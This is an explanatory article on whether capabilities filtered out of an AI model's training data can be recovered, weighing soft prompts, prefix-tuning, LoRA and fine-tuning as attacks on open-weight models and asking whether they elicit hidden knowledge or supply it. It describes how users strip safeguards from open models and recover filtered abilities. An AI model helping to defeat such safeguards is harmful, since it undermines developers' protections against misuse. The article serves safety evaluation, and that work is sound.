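# Can capabilities absent from training data be recovered by optimizing inputs or embeddings?

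## Absent, suppressed and supplied capabilities

Pretraining data filtering means removing documents on a chosen subject from an AI model's training text so that the model never learns that subject. Developers who filter for safety choose subjects they consider hazardous, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens. The target domain is the subject they want to keep out of the model. The retained domain is everything the model should still know, including subjects closely related to the target, such as school biology. A filtered model is one trained from scratch on the reduced data.

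A model whose training data was successfully filtered fails ordinary questions on the target domain. It may still answer them correctly if a determined user runs an automated search for inputs that elicit right answers, or retrains it a little. If the capability appears this way, there are two possible explanations, which can look identical from the outside. The model may have had the capability all along, in which case the filtering did less than the developer thought. Or the user's inputs or retraining data may have supplied knowledge that the model lacked.

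### Why open weights make this matter

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn input text into output text. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can screen users' requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download.

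Releasing a model's weights removes most of the usual protections. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that whoever runs the model can trivially switch off any external filter, and that users have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that developers cannot take back a release, because copies persist wherever people have stored them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, put open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

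Any protection an open model has must be in its weights and must survive people changing them. Filtering the training data is attractive because it keeps the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. EleutherAI, a research group that builds and releases open models, explains in its post *Deep Ignorance* that such a model is of little use to an attacker even with every refusal stripped away. Bengio and colleagues call training-data curation and filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release", but Casper and colleagues concede that anyone can undo any safeguard with enough retraining on enough data. The realistic aim is to make undoing it laborious. Tamper resistance is how much modification a safeguard survives, and researchers usually measure it in training steps or in the amount of text an attacker needs.

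### How a model takes in text and learns

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a list of often several thousand numbers, which the network takes as input in place of the token itself. Someone running their own copy of the model can therefore feed in a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any token.

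The network uses the embeddings to compute a probability for every possible next token. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard interpretation of this loss from information theory. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is the number of bits needed to tell the model the correct token, given its predictions. A token with probability one half takes one bit, and a token with probability one in a thousand takes about ten.

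Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model's weights in the direction that reduces the loss. Pretraining does this across trillions of tokens of general text and gives the model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen body of text, and light fine-tuning uses only a tiny fraction as much text as pretraining. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original tables of weights unchanged and training a small addition to each. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA addition built from two strips of 4,096 by 8 holds 65,536, or about 0.4 per cent as many.

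Gradient descent can also adjust a model's input vectors while its weights stay frozen. The result is a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors that usually match no real words but steer the model toward the answers the user wants.

### Three conditions behind one wrong answer

A model that fails every question on some subject may never have learned it, which is what a developer hopes to achieve by filtering the training data. The model may instead have learned the subject and then had it suppressed by unlearning, in which the developer alters the weights after training so that the model stops showing the knowledge. Or, without any suppression, the model may have knowledge that ordinary prompts do not elicit, perhaps because the questions take a form it rarely saw in training.

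Filtering training data does not guarantee that a model never learns the targeted capability. Filters miss some documents. Models also combine scattered pieces of training text into conclusions that no single document states, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in this way from filtered data.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. This definition is usable, but whether a capability counts as absent then depends on how good the available prompting is. Absence cannot be defined as zero probability either. Li and Liu (2026) observe in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that a language model gives some probability, however small, to a huge range of token sequences,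 including correct answers it has no grounds for. They propose "accessible support" instead, meaning the behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and optimization. Some of these behaviours appear readily, some only after many attempts, and some only after a run of improbable intermediate steps. What counts as accessible changes with the budget, so a claim of absence is incomplete unless it states the budget used.

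### Where a recovered answer can come from

Suppose we invent the fact that the bell in Quellmark's town hall weighs 412 kilograms. A model asked for the weight gives a wrong number. After someone optimizes its input or embeddings, it answers 412.

The figure for the bell's weight may have come from the model's parameters. Suppose a local history in the pretraining text gave it, and the user optimizes a soft prompt on questions about bridges and clocks in other towns, none of which bear on the bell. The prompt makes the model better at short factual questions in general, so the model now gives the bell's weight as well as many other facts.

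Now suppose the developer had filtered out the local history. If the user optimizes a soft prompt on a list of questions and answers that includes the bell, the number passes into the vectors, and the frozen model can produce it from them. A search for "412" in the user's data would expose this. The source is less obvious if the list omits Quellmark and includes only other bells in the county. If one foundry cast nearly all of them from the same mould, optimization will favour 412 as the reply to any question about a bell. The user's data then supplies the answer without mentioning Quellmark. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) identified this problem in research that uses optimized prompts to measure what a model has stored, and distinguished "learning" from "learning to recall". According to the survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), it was still unclear two years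 later whether such prompts score better because they leak new knowledge into the model.

The remaining source is text supplied in the prompt. If the user pastes in a page of the Quellmark town guide, the model reads the figure from that page without any optimization. EleutherAI isolates this case by asking the same question "open-book", with the source passage in the prompt, and "closed-book", without it.

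Elicitation brings out information that the model's weights already hold, while supply adds information through the prompt, the optimizer's data or the fine-tuning data. A model that has no information about the bell and spreads its guesses evenly over a thousand possible values for the bell's weight is about ten bits short of the answer. If it later answers reliably, those ten bits must have been supplied. A multiple-choice question with four options needs only two bits, and blind guessing gets it right a quarter of the time, so a single correct answer is very weak evidence of either elicitation or supply.

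### Telling elicitation from supply

Li and Liu call training elicitation when it makes already accessible behaviour more frequent, and "creation" when it brings new behaviour within reach. They model training that rewards good answers while keeping the model near its starting point. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β sets how strongly the model is kept near that point. A rare answer overtakes a common one when its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of the common answer's old probability divided by the rare one's. If the model gave "500" a probability of one in ten and "412" one in a thousand, that threshold is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6.

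The bell example shows a problem with using this test to evaluate filtering. A model whose training data never mentioned Quellmark will still output 412 once in a thousand tries. If training rewards that answer, it becomes the usual one. This counts as elicitation by the criterion of reach, but the information came from the grader. Reach and origin therefore give different results for short answers, and a developer who wants to know whether filtering worked needs to know the origin. The two criteria agree better for a long procedure with many dependent steps, because no model produces one by chance.

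Donoway and colleagues distinguish eliciting a capability from "teaching" it, and they measure how much a model absorbs from its training data. For each training example, they take the model's loss just before it trains on that example and subtract the finished model's average loss on fresh examples. The sum of these differences is the excess description length. It is close to zero when the training answers are random, because memorizing them does not help the model answer fresh questions. When fine-tuning elicits a capability, the total should be small relative to the improvement, and each further example should contribute less. When it teaches one, the total should be large, and the contribution per example may rise for a while, since a model often has to see examples from many parts of a subject before it can generalize.

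If fine-tuning on ten examples enables a model to recount a town's history, that history was already in the weights, because ten examples are too few to contain it. One example can be enough when it shows which existing ability to use. For instance, the expected answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4" or "a simple addition problem". However, fine-tuning also quickly teaches the expected answer format, which can raise scores early on for reasons unrelated to the subject.

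A more direct test is to train a control model on the same data minus the local history, then run the identical optimization on both models. If the control also answers 412, the optimization was enough to supply the answer. Each control is expensive because it needs its own pretraining run, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's post, includes a release of filtered and unfiltered models that allow this kind of comparison.

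### Routes in order of access

The ways of going after a missing capability differ in what they let the user change.

| What the user changes | Who can do it | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Real tokens in the prompt | Anyone who can send text, including to a closed model | Embeddings and weights |
| Input vectors (a soft prompt) | Someone running their own copy | All weights |
| A few weights (for example LoRA) | Someone with a copy, or a customer where the developer sells fine-tuning | The original weight tables |
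| All weights | Someone with a copy | The design of the network |

Some attacks alter the network's activations while it runs. They intervene deeper than soft prompts, which change only the input, but leave the weights unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues treat these attacks as a separate category.

More access to a model generally gives more room to supply information as well as to elicit it. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most about 312 bits, while twenty free vectors of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits per number, could in principle carry 1.3 million bits. Models seldom come near such ceilings, a point Donoway and colleagues make about weights, but a soft prompt clearly has room for the bell and much more. Success with a handful of real words is therefore better evidence that the answer was already in the weights than success with a soft prompt, and success after heavy fine-tuning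 is the weakest evidence. This ranking fails for long prompts, because pasting a textbook into a chat window supplies a whole subject with the least access of any route.

### Facts, skills and dispositions

The bell's weight is a fact, and facts may be the easiest thing to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can durably remove precise scientific knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small subset of documents. They doubt that it works for dispositions such as toxicity or being willing to comply with harmful requests. A model needs no special information to be rude, and the words it would use are common in the retained domain.

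Casper and colleagues also read the research as suggesting that filtering builds durable safeguards when it covers an entire scientific or engineering domain, but not when it targets simple dispositions or niche scientific topics. They leave open the case of skills closely tied to useful ones, such as offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity. Such skills blur the distinction between elicitation and supply. A model that can find a flaw in a program in order to repair it already has much of what an attacker needs, even if its training data contained no documents on attacks. A few examples might then be enough for the model to combine permitted skills into the forbidden one, with most of the information coming from its weights, even though the filter worked as designed.

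## What a soft prompt can draw out of a frozen model

Theory and small experiments suggest that soft prompts are good at picking out an ability that a network already has and poor at building one that it lacks. But picking out an ability also takes information, which comes from the examples on which the user optimizes the prompt. So what a soft-prompted model can do may not come entirely from its weights, even though the prompt leaves them unchanged.

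### Training a soft prompt

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) described the standard method in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. It requires examples that each pair an input X with a desired output Y. The method puts a soft prompt P, made of p extra embedding vectors, in front of the embeddings of the n tokens in X. The frozen network processes all p + n vectors and assigns a probability to Y. The loss is −log Pr(Y | [P; X]), where [P; X] means the soft prompt followed by the input.

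Gradient descent then works backward through the whole network to reduce this loss, adjusting only the numbers in P. After many rounds, the user puts the resulting P in front of every new input.

Lester and colleagues tested soft prompts on versions of T5, a family of language models from Google, using SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of English comprehension. They usually trained 100 vectors for 30,000 steps, with 32 examples in each step. They started from the embeddings of the possible answers and used a learning rate of 0.3, compared with 0.001 for tuning the weights. In the smaller models, soft prompts did worse than tuning all the weights. In the largest, which had 11 billion weights, they did equally well with less than 1/20,000 as many trained numbers per task.

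The largest model also did well with a soft prompt of one vector, or 4,096 numbers. Lester and colleagues suggest that a larger model needs less of a signal to produce a given behaviour. The result is consistent with the prompt eliciting a skill the model already had, since one vector has little room to store a skill in reading comprehension. But it is weak evidence about facts, because 4,096 numbers can easily store a few of them.

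In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), Li and Liang used a stronger relative of the soft prompt, putting trainable vectors in front of the sequence at every layer of the network instead of only at the input. When they trained only the input vectors, performance dropped significantly. With the full method, performance improved with prefix length up to about 200 vectors for summarizing text and about 10 for describing tables, then fell slightly.

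Any text prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, made from the embeddings of its words, and any soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, made from the activations it produces at each layer. The reverse is not true in either case. Any limit on what prefix-tuning can do therefore also applies to soft prompts and ordinary text.

### How a prefix changes attention

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived such a limit from the way attention heads move information between positions in transformers, the networks behind most language models. At each position, a head gives every token a score z and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. The weight on token j is exp(z_j) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all the tokens. The head then multiplies each token's vector by a fixed table of numbers, the value matrix W. Its output, t, is the weighted average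 of the results.

Now add one prefix vector, s. It gets a score of its own, which adds one term to the sum in the denominator and leaves the other scores alone. If s receives a share a of the attention, the weight on each content token falls to (1 − a) times its old value, and the head's output becomes

a·Ws + (1 − a)·t.

Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the prefix takes half the attention, the weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first token still gets twice as much as the second. No choice of s can change that ratio. The vector Ws does not depend on the content, so the prefix shifts the output in a fixed direction, and the content affects only the size of the shift. Fine-tuning can change the scores, and therefore which tokens a head attends to.

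With several prefix vectors, the push can take more directions. But when Petrov and colleagues examined trained prefixes, they found that attention was divided among the vectors in nearly the same way whatever the input, so the direction of the push varied little. They also confirmed that a prefix at the first layer of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, left the relative attention among content tokens unchanged.

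### Old skills, combined skills and new ones

Petrov and colleagues tested this implication on transformers small enough to train from scratch. They trained a one-layer, one-head model to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91 per cent accuracy. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. Full fine-tuning achieved 85 per cent accuracy. A one-vector prefix achieved 0 per cent, because the head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first and the prefix could not reverse that.

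They trained another one-layer model, with four heads, on four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Nothing in the input showed which task applied, so the model picked one roughly at random and was right about a quarter of the time on each. A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on that task to 90–98 per cent. The model seems to have computed all four answers in parallel, and the fixed shift from the prefix was enough to select one.

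Prefixes could also combine skills. A deeper model trained on the same four tasks had never sorted digits and then added one to each, but a prefix of ten vectors got it to do so with 93 per cent accuracy. The same method reached only 1 per cent accuracy at replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs in the sequence. The model had not learned to count matches, although the task is easy for a transformer.

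The sorting-and-adding result supports the earlier concern that a filtered model might combine permitted skills into a forbidden one. If the model has already learned the steps, a prefix only needs to supply the instruction to combine them.

### What more layers change

The limit on attention applies to one layer at a time. A prefix at one layer changes that layer's outputs, which are the inputs to the next, so it can affect attention further up. Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. Write u for Ws, and t_i and t_j for the outputs that the lower layer would have produced at positions i and j without the prefix. The upper layer scores a pair of positions by multiplying their vectors together through a fixed matrix H. With the prefix in place, that score is the sum of four terms:

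- a_i·a_j·(u·Hu), which contains no content
- a_j·(1 − a_i)·(t_i·Hu), which contains the content at position i
- a_i·(1 − a_j)·(u·Ht_j), which contains the content at position j
- (1 − a_i)·(1 − a_j)·(t_i·Ht_j), which is the original comparison of the two positions, scaled down.

The prefix can therefore change how much attention a token receives in the upper layer based on that token's content, but it cannot add a new way of comparing two tokens, because that would require changing H. Counting repeated digits requires such a comparison.

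In real transformers, each attention layer is followed by an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately and whose effects are much harder to track. Petrov and colleagues have no general proof for deep networks and rely on a further experiment. In a four-layer model, LoRA with the smallest possible additions to the MLPs reached 92 per cent on the counting task, while a prefix of 12 vectors, with the same number of trainable parameters, scored zero. LoRA left the attention matrices untouched here, so it must have worked by changing what the MLPs passed on to later layers. The number of trainable parameters is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve unless we also know where in the network they are.

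Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) softened their conclusions in the conference version of their paper. They changed their description of prefix-tuning from "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning to "potentially less expressive", and replaced the claim that it "cannot" learn novel tasks that need new attention patterns with "may not be able to". The caution is reasonable, since nearly all the experiments used toy models.

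Other researchers have proved limits for networks whose weights are fixed in advance. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) shows that for a single-layer transformer, under mild assumptions, there are small sets of examples that no soft prompt can reproduce, however long it is. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) drops the restriction to one layer. It proves that the number of separate input–output pairs a prompt can add grows at most in proportion to its length, and that each transformer has a ceiling that no prompt can exceed, however long. A prompt below that ceiling can still carry many facts, so these proofs do not rule out that the prompt itself supplies the information. They also take the network as given, and specially constructed transformers can do far more with a prompt.

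### A prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, approach the same question through the training objective. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of sources, each with its own regularities. They treat each kind of source as a task, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model gets no label identifying which task produced a given text.

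In this situation, a Bayesian mixture has the lowest possible average loss on the training distribution, so a network with enough capacity and training should come to behave almost exactly like one. Each task starts with a prior weight equal to its frequency in training. The mixture multiplies this prior weight by the probability that the task assigns to the text so far, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Its prediction is the weighted average of the tasks' predictions.

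On this view, a prompt is evidence about which task is under way. If the target is a single task with a prior weight above zero, some sequence of ordinary tokens, possibly a long one, will concentrate nearly all the weight on it. A prior weight of zero stays at zero, because evidence can only multiply it, but the model may still do well if another task in the mixture makes the same predictions. A prompt fails when the target needs behaviour that no task in the mixture provides. Genewein and colleagues call such a task "substantially" novel.

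For example, suppose a predictor trains on sequences from many coins, with every probability of heads (the coin's bias) equally common. After h heads in n flips, the ideal prediction for the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). To make it predict heads with probability 0.2, a user could supply a prompt with 1 head in 8 flips, which gives 2/10, or one with 19 heads in 98 flips, which gives 20/100. But if the next flip is a head, the short prompt's prediction jumps to 3/11, or 0.273, while the long prompt's rises only to 21/101, or 0.208. The ideal predictor for a coin with a bias of 0.2 would predict 0.2 after every flip, so the longer prompt comes closer to this ideal.

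Now take an invented case that Genewein and colleagues did not test, in which training included only coins with a bias of 0.5 or more. The ideal prediction is always an average of numbers that are at least 0.5, so no prompt made of ordinary flips can bring it lower. Even a thousand tails in a row would only push it down towards 0.5. If the user then flips a coin with a bias of 0.2, the best available prediction is 0.5, and the excess loss on each flip is at least

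0.2·ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8·ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.193 nats.

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and 0.193 nats is about 0.28 bits. Over 100 flips, the predictor falls about 28 bits short of one that uses the coin's true bias. Fine-tuning on a few hundred flips of the new coin could remove the shortfall, because it would change the mixture.

### The coin experiments

Genewein and colleagues checked the theory on a small one-layer transformer and a small LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory. They trained both on 100-flip sequences from coins of every bias, then tuned prefixes or weights on 50-flip sequences from a different source and tested the results on 200-flip sequences. Since the ideal predictor for each source is known exactly, they could measure how far each method fell short of it.

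| Network before tuning | Target | Soft prompt of six vectors | Tuning the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either, trained on coins of every bias | One coin of bias 0.2 | Optimal | Most methods do very well |
| Either, trained on coins of every bias | A coin of bias 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chance | Better than no tuning, but not optimal | Full tuning is optimal, as is LoRA on the transformer |
| Untrained transformer | The same two-coin mixture | Close to optimal for 50 flips, then much worse | LoRA is very effective |
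| Untrained transformer | Coins of every bias | Close to optimal for 50 flips, then much worse | LoRA is very effective |
| Untrained LSTM | Either of these two | Very little effect | Better than the soft prompt |

For the single coin, Genewein and colleagues also tried all 64 possible prompts of six real flips, and none was optimal. By the formula, one head in six flips gives a prediction of 0.25 and no heads gives 0.125, with nothing in between. Six flips are also too few to hold the prediction steady. Six optimized vectors gave the right prediction and held it steady, because they put the network into an internal state that no six flips could produce. A failed search over real tokens therefore does not show that a soft prompt of the same length will fail.

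No kind of prefix worked for the mixture, in which the coin's probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8 and the predictor isn't told which. The ideal predictor starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.68 after a single head. A prompt of three heads and three tails also starts the trained predictor at 0.5, but one more head moves it only to 5/9, or 0.556, because the prompt was evidence for a fair coin. To match the ideal predictor, a prompt would have to leave 0.2 and 0.8 equally likely and rule out everything in between. But the trained predictor starts from a uniform prior over all biases, and from there flips can only produce a distribution with a single peak. This proof doesn't cover soft prompts, since their vectors are not flips, but they failed too, and lengthening them from 6 vectors to 25 did not help.

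Both 0.2 and 0.8 were well within the training range. The obstacle was the combination of uncertainty that the target required, so a task can be impossible to elicit with a prompt even when the network was trained on all its parts.

### Where the number 0.2 came from

The single-coin result is only partly elicitation. The network could already predict coins of any bias, but before tuning it did not favor a bias of 0.2 over 0.7. The value 0.2 came from the 256,000 sequences on which Genewein and colleagues optimized the prompt.

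The same applies to the invented bell in Quellmark's town hall. In Bayesian terms, a model that has never read about the bell still assigns some prior probability to a weight of 412 kilograms, so a prompt can select that figure, but the figure comes from the user's data. For a filtered model, the theory is therefore more reassuring about unfamiliar procedures than about short facts.

The untrained networks had random weights, so the prompt could not have recalled anything learned in pretraining. Yet six vectors made the transformer predict coin flips almost as well as possible for 50 flips. Genewein and colleagues conclude that fairly complex ways of learning from context are "easily available in the untrained net", and the optimizer found one of them using the prompt-tuning data. The weights were still essential, because the same procedure did almost nothing for the LSTM.

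Coin flipping is a simple task, and the result may not carry over to language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used prefix-tuning to test what information GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had encoded. The tuned prefixes did far better on the trained model than on a version with random weights, where they barely beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer, which a prefix can learn from its training examples alone. Running the same optimization on a random network is an easy addition to the filtered control model described earlier. It shows how much the prompt's own data can achieve with the network's design alone, but not with a model that has learned everything except the target domain.

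### Why real models depart from the ideal

The Bayesian account describes a perfectly trained network. Genewein and colleagues note that a real network may behave differently because it has limited capacity and data, and its training stops before it reaches the best possible solution. The theory also assumes inputs like those in the training data. Soft prompts deliberately break that assumption, and how far they can push a large model remains an empirical question. In the invented case of coins with a bias of at least 0.5, a real network might well predict less than 0.5 after a long run of tails, because it was never trained to stop at 0.5.

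It is also hard to say what counts as new to a large model. The researchers chose the training distribution in the coin experiments, but for a model trained on trillions of tokens, nobody can list the tasks in the mixture or their prior weights. A value that never came up in training is not new in the relevant sense if it lies within a range the model covers, such as a bias of 0.2 for a model trained on coins with biases across the full range. Large models can also follow instructions and carry out algorithms described in their context, which widens the range further. Genewein and colleagues show that in the extreme case of an idealized predictor whose mixture contains every computable task, each task has a prompt that can bring it out, though the prompt may have to be very long.

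Filtering out documents on a subject removes some tasks from the mixture and lowers the weight of others. Whether some combination of permitted tasks still makes the same predictions as the removed ones depends on the documents that remain. This is easy to see in a toy model with four tasks, but in a large model it has to be tested by experiment.

### Learned words for skills

Researchers had already trained soft vectors to act as new words for things such as a visual concept or a software tool. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) apply the idea to skills in *Skill Neologisms*. They optimize a few vectors for one skill and add them to a frozen model's vocabulary, so that a user can put them anywhere in a prompt. Unlike an ordinary soft prompt, which sits at the front and serves one task, a skill token is meant to combine with other instructions, including other skill tokens.

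Some ordinary words already seem to work like this. Berthon and colleagues gave several open models three worked examples of a logical operation on strings of bits and asked them to solve a fourth. Adding the word "XOR", the name of the operation that outputs 1 when two bits differ, raised accuracy more than a full verbal description did. Adding "XNOR", the name of the opposite operation, did not help. "XOR" is about 15 times as common in print, so the models had probably seen it often enough to link the word to the procedure.

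For their main experiment, they fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to perform seven operations on strings of digits, singly and in combination, and then froze it. They trained skill tokens for two further operations. One moves the last digit to the front, so that 472 becomes 247. The other replaces odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1, so that 472 becomes 101. Each skill had 20 vectors, or 17,920 numbers, trained on 100,000 examples that combined the new operation with six of the seven old ones.

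Skill tokens, ordinary soft prompts and LoRA all came close to perfect accuracy on the kinds of combination they had trained on. When the new operation had to combine with the old one left out of training, skill tokens averaged 85 per cent accuracy for the odd-and-even operation and 72 per cent for the shift, while soft prompts did less well and LoRA did worst. In a separate test with one old operation held out, this ability to combine improved as the researchers added vectors, up to about 20, and then declined. Berthon and colleagues suggest that a small number of vectors lacks the capacity to memorize particular combinations and so has to capture the skill in general form. Two skill tokens trained separately also worked together, and did better than a prompt containing between 10 and 100 worked examples of each skill.

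This does not necessarily contradict Petrov and colleagues, even though the frozen model acquired two operations that were not among its seven. The odd-and-even operation is equivalent to applying two of the seven in turn. The first adds 1 to each digit, and the second replaces odd digits with 1 and even digits with 0, so 472 becomes 583 and then 101, which is the right answer. The tokens may cause the model to apply these steps or similar ones. The shift can't be built so simply from the seven, but the model had trained on general text before the digit tasks and may have learned to rotate a sequence then. Berthon and colleagues expect the method to work only when the target is reasonably close to what the model saw in pretraining.

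They also tested two natural-language forms of argument that a Llama model with 3 billion weights was bad at producing on request: modus ponens (if A then B; A; therefore B) and the statistical syllogism, which argues from what is true of most members of a group to what is probably true of one. They trained the tokens on 300 examples per skill, with answers written by GPT-5, and the two tokens together got the model to use both forms in one short text. The tokens probably elicited abilities the model already had, because modus ponens is common in ordinary writing and the prompts included a definition and an example. Neither experiment included a model known to lack the skill, so neither shows that skill tokens can restore a skill that filtering removed.

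### When an optimized prompt fails

Petrov and colleagues propose prefix-tuning as a test of what a model can do, because if prefix-tuning fails on a task, the model probably lacks one of the skills the task requires. A developer could run this test on a filtered model, but prefix-tuning can also fail for other reasons.

A soft prompt may be unable to change the form of a model's answers. T5 was originally trained to fill in gaps in a text, and every answer began with a special marker. When Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts on these models, several mid-sized ones scored zero on many tasks because they never produced an answer in the permitted form. Repeated runs gave the same results, so chance did not explain them. Soft prompts worked much more reliably after the researchers trained the models further on continuing ordinary text. The earlier prompts most likely failed to override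 the output format the models had learned, but a tester who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the models could not understand the questions.

The search can also fail. The survey *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes soft prompt training as often unstable and typically less effective than LoRA. Searching over real tokens is more fundamentally difficult because gradient descent cannot move smoothly from one word to another. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best prompt of reasonable length is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A good text prompt may therefore exist even when a long search fails to find one.

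A recent experiment on images shows how hard a failure can be to interpret. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports tests of how well a frozen vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, could locate objects in 20 unusual kinds of image, with ten training examples per kind. Soft prompts of one to three vectors raised the average score from 10.8 to 14.2 out of 100, which equalled the best LoRA result. These vectors came after the image in the input, so they could attend to its content. Petrov and colleagues left open whether vectors in that position escape the limits on prefixes.

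On medical images, the soft prompts scored 0.0 and the best LoRA setting scored 0.7. Grounding DINO, a separate object-detection network, scored 35.3 after fine-tuning on the same ten-example sets. The paper treats the vision-language model's near-zero scores as consistent with medical knowledge being "genuinely absent" from it. That may be right, but Grounding DINO also had little usable medical knowledge at first, scoring only 0.4 before fine-tuning, and ten examples were enough to overcome that. It also beat the vision-language model on industrial images, 41.0 to 8.7, which suggests that the vision-language model is generally bad at marking the positions of objects. To separate missing knowledge from this weakness, researchers would need to repeat the test on a copy of the model trained on medical images.

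## When the input itself carries the missing information

A series of proofs shows that some transformers can approximate any function in a very broad class if they get the right prompt. The prompts in these proofs supply the missing information, because they contain either the function itself or enough information to pick it out from a huge number of alternatives. The proofs therefore don't contradict the limits on soft prompts or show that data filtering is pointless. But before treating a successful soft prompt as evidence of hidden knowledge, a tester has to rule out that the prompt supplied the capability in one of these ways.

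### Proofs that a prompt is enough

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* proves one such theorem alongside the limits described earlier. The theorem covers functions that turn one sequence of vectors into another without changing too abruptly. Rounding all inputs and outputs to a grid leaves only finitely many functions. The proof constructs a transformer whose weights store all of them, and the prompt selects which one to apply.

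Suppose that rounding leaves four possible inputs and four possible outputs. There are then 4⁴ = 256 possible functions, so specifying one by index takes 8 bits. Listing its four outputs directly, at two bits each, also takes 8 bits. The index is no shorter because a network that contains every function has no information about which one is right. Similarly, if a network contained all 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answer keys to a test of 1,000 questions with four choices each, identifying the correct key would take 2,000 bits, as many as the key itself. A prompt that did this would elicit a capability by the criterion of reach, even though it would supply all the answers by the criterion of origin.

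The network in this proof has to get deeper as the required accuracy rises. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, keep the network fixed and lengthen only the prefix. For functions of a single input vector, one attention head is enough. Petrov's doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), which includes this work, explains that each prefix vector holds a location and the function's value there. The head compares the input with all the locations, gives the most attention to the closest ones and outputs a weighted average of their values. The locations must all lie on a sphere because attention compares vectors by their dot product, which could otherwise be larger for a long vector than for a near one.

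*Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function if given a suitable prompt. An ordinary computer has much the same property, but it does not contain a program until someone installs it.

In each of these proofs, the researchers choose the network's weights specifically to make it work. Petrov thinks pretraining on real data is unlikely to produce such weights.

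### Writing a function into a prompt

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that the weights don't need to be specially chosen. Their network has one attention layer with a single head and random, untrained weights. They prove that, with probability one, such a network can approximate any reasonably smooth function when given a suitable soft prompt.

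Their construction starts from n sample points x_1 to x_n and the function's values at those points, y_1 to y_n. Each sample gets one prompt vector, p_i. When the network processes a new input x, its attention head gives p_i a score and multiplies p_i by the value weights. Hsu and Lai choose p_i so that

- its contribution to the output is y_i
- its score is x·x_i/h² − |x_i|²/2h² + β.

The bandwidth h sets how far each sample's influence reaches. The constant β raises the scores of all the prompt vectors, so that the input puts almost no attention weight on itself.

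These conditions amount to a few linear equations. In the experiments, each input had three coordinates and each prompt vector had 256 numbers, which gives five equations in 256 unknowns. With random weights, the equations almost always have a solution, and Hsu and Lai take the shortest vector that satisfies them.

The score differs from −|x − x_i|²/2h² + β only by |x|²/2h², which is the same for every sample and therefore cancels when the head converts scores into weights. The network's output is then approximately

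Σ k_i·y_i / Σ k_i, where k_i = exp(−|x − x_i|²/2h²).

This is the Nadaraya–Watson kernel estimator, a statistical method from 1964 that predicts a value by averaging over nearby samples.

The network can approximate the square of a number without squaring anything, by taking a weighted average of known squares. With samples at 0, 1 and 2 and a bandwidth of 0.5, the input 1.5 gives the samples at 1 and 2 a weight of 0.607 each and the sample at 0 a weight of 0.011. The weighted average of their squares, 1, 4 and 0, is 2.48, while the true square is 2.25. With five samples spaced 0.5 apart and a bandwidth of 0.25, the answer improves to 2.30.

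The average squared error falls roughly as n^(−2α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of vectors, α describes how smooth the function is (at most 1 here), and d is the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary. When α = 1, halving the error takes four times as many vectors on a two-dimensional surface and 64 times as many in ten dimensions. Hsu and Lai tested the two-dimensional case on the surface of a sphere, and their prompted network was virtually indistinguishable from the kernel estimator.

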